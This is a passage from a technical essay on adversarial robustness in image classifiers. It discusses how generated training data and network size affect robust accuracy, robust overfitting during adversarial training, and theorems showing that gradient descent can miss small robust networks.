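Even crude generated images can help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and sampled from it. The samples were extremely blurry, but mixing them with real images in the right proportion raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Better images help more. Wang and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. Using a million generated images in each case, they found robust accuracy of 57.78% at an FID of 35.5 and 63.35% at an FID of 1.8.

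Gowal and colleagues came close to directly testing whether small networks can be robust when data are plentiful. They treated the output of a generative adversarial network called BigGAN as the true distribution, trained classifiers on its images and tested them on 10,000 new ones. Robust error fell close to zero for all the networks, including ResNet-18.

About 11 million parameters are therefore enough for this distribution, and exponential size is unnecessary. The images resemble CIFAR-10, with the same classes and number of pixels, but they are less varied. When Gowal and colleagues looked for each BigGAN image's nearest neighbour among real and generated images, 70% of the neighbours were other BigGAN images, compared with 42% for the diffusion model. Real photographs could need larger networks.

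Network size mattered much more when the data were poor. In another experiment, 99% of the training images were Gaussian blurs and 1% came from BigGAN. When that 1% included all ten classes, the largest network was 17.4 points more robust than ResNet-18. ResNet-18 had almost no robust error when it trained on good data, so an advantage for larger networks can result from poor data.

### How size and data trade off

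Bartoldson and colleagues measured the trade-off by training eight sizes of network on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. With $n$ parameters and $N$ images, they modelled the test loss under attack as

$$L(n,N)=\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{N^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The constant $E$ would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite data. Better images lower $B$ and $E$.

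A training run's computation is proportional to $nN$. For good images, the best network size grows as the 0.48th power of the computation and the best number of images as the 0.52nd power, so the two should grow at nearly the same rate. For the worst images, a simpler fit gives powers of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images. Adding more bad images helps little, so it is better to use the computation on a larger network.

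These powers also imply an answer to which shortage comes first. Minimizing $L$ for a fixed product $nN$ gives

$$\frac{A/n^\alpha}{B/N^\beta}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}=\frac{0.48}{0.52}\approx0.92.$$

In a well-balanced run with good images, limited network size and limited data contribute almost equally to the loss. Data are the tighter limit when the network is too large for this balance, as when a network with tens of millions of parameters trains on 50,000 images.

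Wang and colleagues' most robust network was also too large by this measure. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million parameters. Slightly better generated images may explain part of the difference.

At $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, thousands of times the computation of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, one fit predicts a loss of 0.61 with high-quality generated images. Limited size and limited data together account for only 0.05 of that loss. The other 0.56 is $E$, which perfect images would lower to 0.48. The remaining 0.48 corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, which the group attributes to attacks that change what people see in an image.

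Those numbers are extrapolations, and they depend on the chosen formula. The formula assumes that the effect of each shortage fades smoothly as a power law, so the fit could miss a class of images that only a vastly larger network could handle. The robustness lost on those images would be counted in $E$. Like the other CIFAR-10 experiments, these used a single image size, so they can't show how $A$ or $\alpha$ changes with the dimension.

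Larger runs have continued to improve robust accuracy, but they take a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. They estimate that matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for that network. The highest CIFAR-10 figure in Bunzel's 2026 compilation of the RobustBench leaderboard is only slightly higher, at 75.28%.

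*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 56.42% robust accuracy on ImageNet at half the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The network was first pretrained on a separate image collection. Adversarial training on ImageNet alone gave 49.40%, and adding 4 million generated images raised this to 54.34%. The remaining gain came from training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model.

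This last technique also works without generated images. When Huang and colleagues applied it to WideResNet-34-10 on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy rose from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. The classifier's size and training images did not change.

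## Whether training misses small robust networks

Huang and colleagues made WideResNet-34-10 more robust by changing only how they trained it. There might therefore be much more robust networks of practical size that gradient descent fails to find. Part of this is easy to confirm, because adversarial training often produces a fairly robust network partway through and then makes it less robust.

### The same network before and after

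Rice and colleagues recorded robust test error throughout adversarial training on four datasets. The table compares the lowest error during training with the final error, which is the average over the last five passes through the data. The last column shows the rise as a fraction of the final error.

| Data | Attack | Lowest error | Final error | Rise | Share of final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
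| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points | 14% |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 points | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 points | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 points | 9% |
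| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points | 27% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 points | 34% |

Network size is constant within each row, so it can explain at most the error that remains at the best point. The ImageNet rows are less certain than the others because they come from continuing to train networks that another group released, the final $\ell_\infty$ error fluctuated by about nine points, and the paper also gives the $\ell_2$ radius as 128/255.

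Using the test set to choose when to stop training could make early stopping look better than it is. Rice and colleagues checked this on a smaller residual network by holding out 1,000 training images and stopping at the lowest error on those. Robust test error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they got when they chose the stopping point on the test set.

Early stopping also produced much of the improvement that researchers had credited to better training methods. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They also tried penalizing large weights, masking part of each training image, blending pairs of images, and adding 500,000 extra images. Only the extra images did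 clearly better than early stopping, with a lowest robust error of 40.2%.

Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of many widths and found that robust error on new images rose substantially during training at every width, although the lowest error kept falling as the networks grew. This counts against the argument that size contributes indirectly to the decline in robustness. A defender of the size explanation could argue that a small network may be unable to fit every attacked training image and also stay robust elsewhere, so further training forces it to give up robustness on new images. Larger networks should then decline less. Wang and colleagues found that training on more images, in their case generated ones, does prevent the rise in error.

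Network size doesn't explain all of the remaining 43.2% either. Wang and colleagues later used generated images to train a network of the same depth and width, and its robust error was about 33%.

### What changes late in training

Clean accuracy barely moves while robust accuracy falls, which suggests that the network keeps what it has learned about the classes and loses something else. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the most robust saved copy of a network with the final copy, looking at the test images that only the earlier copy classifies correctly under attack. The final copy still classifies these images correctly without an attack, but a smaller change is now enough to fool it. The paper's explanation is that the network has memorized noise from its training images, and that an attacker can exploit this noise to override the useful features.

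A better optimizer does not fix robust overfitting. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), the Muon optimizer reached about 40–44% accuracy under attacks in several norms within 10 to 15 passes through the training data, compared with 25–35% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Several of the Muon runs still declined later. The paper lists cuts in the learning rate, momentum from earlier updates and the limited number of training images as factors. When Rice and colleagues had earlier tried lowering the learning rate more gradually, the error curves became smoother but still rose, and the lowest error was higher.

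Researchers have not agreed on a single cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains the decline through features that classes share, and it cites earlier explanations based on wrong labels and on differences in loss between training images. None of these explanations depends on the network having too few parameters.

### Memorized noise without a size gap

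Li and Li proved that adversarial training can produce a CGRO classifier by memorizing noise. The theorem is in the same paper as their argument about network size, but it does not require a size gap.

Each input in the theorem consists of $P$ patches of $d_1$ numbers. One patch contains the signal $\alpha y w^*$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $w^*$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The other patches contain Gaussian noise at right angles to $w^*$, so they carry no information about the label. The network applies the same filters $w_1,\dots,w_R$ to every patch. In the simplest case, and without a constant factor, it computes

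$$f(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\langle w_r,X[j]\rangle^3.$$

The attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$. The best attack shrinks the signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\delta$. The radius is almost as large as the signal,

$$\delta=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_1}\,\mathrm{polylog}(d_1)}\Big),$$

so only a small fraction of the signal survives. The loss is a weighted sum of the clean loss and the loss under attack. Training then goes through three stages:

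1. The filters start to align with $w^*$ and soon classify the clean inputs correctly.
2. The signal part of the filters almost stops growing. The clean inputs now have little loss left to reduce. The attacked inputs have plenty, but their effect on the signal part is proportional to $(\alpha-\delta)^3$, which is tiny.
3. The filters grow along the noise in individual training inputs until that noise gives each input the right label even under attack.

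On a new clean input, the full signal outweighs the unfamiliar noise. Under attack, the signal's contribution shrinks to $((\alpha-\delta)/\alpha)^3$ of its original size, and the noise determines the predicted label. Because the noise is equally likely to point either way, the robust test error is at least $\tfrac12-o(1)$. The clean test error and robust training error still go to zero.

Yet one filter is enough for a robust classifier. With $w_1=w^*$ and all other filters set to zero, the noise patches contribute nothing, and the output under the strongest attack is

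$$f(X)=y(\alpha-\delta)^3.$$

This has the right sign for every input, and the attacker would have to move the signal a further $\alpha-\delta$ to reach the decision boundary. The classifier needs only $d_1$ parameters. The number of filters in the network Li and Li train is proportional to the number of training inputs, so the network could easily represent this classifier. In this example, training leads to the CGRO classifier, and a robust classifier doesn't require a larger network.

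### Limits of the patch theorem

Li and Li confine the attack to the signal patch to simplify the analysis, but the restriction also affects whether a robust classifier exists. If the signal can appear in any patch, an attacker who is allowed to change every patch can turn a positive input with its signal in patch 1 and a negative input with its signal in patch 2 into the same input. That input has $\tfrac12\alpha w^*$ in patch 1, $-\tfrac12\alpha w^*$ in patch 2 and no noise. Each change has a length of only about $0.71\alpha$, because the noise is weak compared with the signal. This is within the theorem's radius, so no network of any size could be robust to such an attacker.

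The theorem's attack radius is also extreme relative to the distance between classes. When two inputs of opposite classes have their signals in the same patch, those signals are $2\alpha$ apart, so $\delta/\alpha$ corresponds to the ratio $\delta/\varepsilon$ for real images. In the theorem this ratio approaches 1 as $d_1$ grows, whereas Yang and colleagues' measurements give about 0.29 for CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An attack that weak would leave much more of the signal for training to use, at least if pixel distance reasonably reflects the strength of useful features.

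Li and Li ran a simulation to confirm the theorem, but it is not a proper test because they set $\delta=\alpha=10$. They described this as allowed by their assumptions, which require $\delta<\alpha$. They trained ten filters on 20 inputs, each with two patches of 100 numbers. The network was 100% accurate on the training inputs, with and without attacks. On new inputs, its clean accuracy was 98.5% and its robust accuracy was 17.5%.

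At $\delta=\alpha$ the attacker can erase the signal. The remaining noise looks the same for both labels, so no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy. Since no robust network existed, the poor result cannot show that training missed one.

The reported figure is also too low for the attack in the theorem. That attack erases the signal and leaves the noise untouched, so the trained network should still classify about half the inputs correctly. The PGD attack that Li and Li used for testing probably also changed the noise patch. A better test would confine the attack to the signal and use a radius of 9. The single filter would then classify every attacked input correctly, so any failure of the trained network would be due to training.

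### Robust networks that ordinary training misses

The clearest proofs that gradient descent can miss a robust network concern ordinary training, without attacks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give a simple example. Take $d$ training points $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, one along each coordinate axis, half of them positive and half negative. Two networks with one ReLU unit per point fit them perfectly:

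$$f_{\text{robust}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}y_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{2\langle x_i,x\rangle}{d}-1\Big),\qquad f_{\text{fragile}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}y_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{\langle x_i,x\rangle}{d}\Big).$$

At the training point $x_i$, both networks output exactly $y_i$, and only unit $i$ is active. In the robust network, every other unit receives an input of $-1$, so a small change to $x_i$ cannot activate it. In the fragile network, every other unit receives an input of exactly 0, so even a tiny change can activate it. An attacker can therefore move $x_i$ a little towards all $d/2$ points of the other class at once. The unit for each of those points then adds a small amount to the output, and together these amounts flip the label.

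For $d=3{,}072$, this attack has an $\ell_2$ length of about 2.8. No attack shorter than $\sqrt d/2\approx27.7$ can fool the robust network at a training point. The two networks have the same number of units, so size does not explain the difference in robustness.

Gradient descent is drawn to networks like the fragile one because they fit the data with smaller weights. Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and two common losses. Once the training loss is low enough, the parameters converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

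$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

For linear classifiers, this problem also maximizes the distance from the training points to the boundary. For ReLU networks, it can leave the boundary much closer to the points than necessary. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for $N$ nearly orthogonal training points with a fixed share in each class, every solution of the first-order conditions is vulnerable at every training point to the same perturbation, up to sign, of size about $\sqrt{d/N}$. This holds at any width, even though a network with $N$ units can resist attacks of order $\sqrt d$.

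The proof covers at most about $d$ training points, or about $\sqrt d$ if they are random. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, a single small perturbation could still flip the labels of at least 92% of them. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But these results only concern robustness on the training points. The robust network in the proof also memorizes those points, using one unit for each, and might not be robust on new data.

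### The same failure on new data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed that limitation. Their data form $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ of length $\sqrt d$, and every point in a cluster has the same label $y_j$. A network with one unit per cluster,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\,\sigma\Big(\frac{4\langle\mu_j,x\rangle}{d}-2\Big),$$

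classifies almost all new points correctly and withstands any $\ell_2$ attack up to $\sqrt d/8$. It has about $kd$ parameters. Gradient flow instead leads to a network that classifies new clean points equally well but that an attack of size about $\sqrt{d/k}$ can fool. The attack moves a point against its label along the direction $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, which combines all the cluster centres. As in the earlier proof, making the network wider does not help.

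A shortage of data does not explain this failure. About $k\ln^2 d$ training points are enough to include every cluster. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point would be robust with the same training set. Gradient flow still converges to a fragile network, even though a small robust one exists.

The result is weaker at realistic dimensions. For $d=3{,}072$ and exactly orthogonal centres of length about 55, the theorem's conditions allow at most $k=9$ clusters if points typically lie at a distance of 1 from their centre. The trained network's weakness relative to the robust one grows like $\sqrt k$, so it is at most 3 here, ignoring constants. Tighter clusters allow a larger $k$, up to about 307, but new points are then almost copies of training points. With the widest clusters the theorem covers, no number of clusters meets its conditions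 at this dimension. The theorem therefore establishes that training can cause fragility in principle, but it gives little indication of how much fragility training causes for data as varied as photographs.

Neither proof covers adversarial training, which is a more basic limitation. An attacker who follows the gradient would quickly find the direction $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, and training would then penalize the network for depending on it. The results explain why networks trained on clean data are fragile, but they don't imply that adversarial training fails in the same way. Frei and colleagues do show, as Li and Li do with their single filter, that a large enough network doesn't guarantee robustness.

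Longer training does not seem to make ordinary networks robust either. Small networks had appeared to become robust when trained long after they had fit MNIST. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) traces most of this effect to numerical errors, since most of the apparent robustness did not develop when the calculations used 64-bit instead of 32-bit precision. The paper also finds that extra training does not make residual networks robust, although weak attacks can make them appear so.

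### When adversarial training finds the signal

Adversarial training can also produce a network that fits its training set perfectly and is robust on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that this can happen in a simplified vision transformer, a network with an attention layer that weights each patch of an image. They cite earlier proofs for linear classifiers (2023) and two-layer networks (2024).

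Their data resemble Li and Li's. One patch contains a signal of length $\|\mu\|$, which points in one of two orthogonal directions depending on the label. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each coordinate. The attacker may change every patch by up to $\delta$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. Whether the network learns the signal or the noise depends on the signal-to-noise ratio,

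$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d_1}},$$

and on the number of training inputs $N$. All training inputs of a class share the same signal, so their pushes on the network add up, while the noise in each input is different. The network therefore favours the signal when $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large enough. The theorem distinguishes two ranges of the radius:

- **Small radius.** If $\delta$ is at most of order $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is a width inside the attention layer, attention learns to focus on the signal. It is then enough for $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to exceed some constant.
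- **Moderate radius.** If $\delta$ is larger but still at most some fraction of $\|\mu\|$, the attack prevents attention from learning, and the network behaves like a linear model. Then $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ must be at least of order $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the robust training loss that the trainer wants to reach.

In both ranges the robust training loss falls to $\epsilon$, and the robust test error is at most

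$$\exp\Big(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\delta)^2}{\sigma_p^2}\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. The numerator measures how much signal the attack leaves. The bound is close to zero when the remaining signal is much larger than the noise in a single direction.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25% once $\delta$ reaches $\|\mu\|$. Robustness is already impossible at about $0.71\|\mu\|$, because the two possible signals are orthogonal and their midpoint is that far from each. An attacker with that radius can move either signal to the midpoint and leave the noise unchanged, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time. The fraction of $\|\mu\|$ that the theorem allows for a moderate radius must therefore be below 0.71.

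In experiments on artificial data, Zhang and colleagues varied $N$ from 2 to 22 and the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.16 to 16. A clear boundary separated networks with high robust test accuracy from those with low, and followed the predicted form $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\approx\text{constant}$. They found similar patterns on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet after adding noise to the images. But the attack radius in their basic $\ell_2$ experiments was only 5% of the signal's length, so these runs provide little evidence about attacks that remove most of the signal.

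That is the main difference from Li and Li's theorem, in which only about $1/\sqrt{d_1}$ of the signal survives. The cubic activation there also makes a weak signal much weaker. If an attack leaves a tenth of the signal, a linear filter's output falls to a tenth of its original value, but a cubic filter's output falls to a thousandth. Li and Li note that linear models can be robust on new data after adversarial training, and they chose a nonlinear network partly because linear models do not reproduce the CGRO pattern. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which linear regression models that fit noisy data become steeper and therefore easier to attack.

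Photographs seem to fall between these two regimes. On CIFAR-10, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that the decline during training is relatively slight at a radius of 2/255 and more severe at larger radii. One would expect this if stronger attacks leave less of the signal and make memorization the easier way to reduce the training loss.

The number of images also matters. In Li and Li's theorem, the time training takes to memorize the noise grows in proportion to $N$. Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-18, which had almost no robust error on new BigGAN images, shows that gradient descent does not always miss small robust networks. With only 50,000 photographs, it is hard to separate failures of the training method from a shortage of data, because adding images also changes which network training finds.
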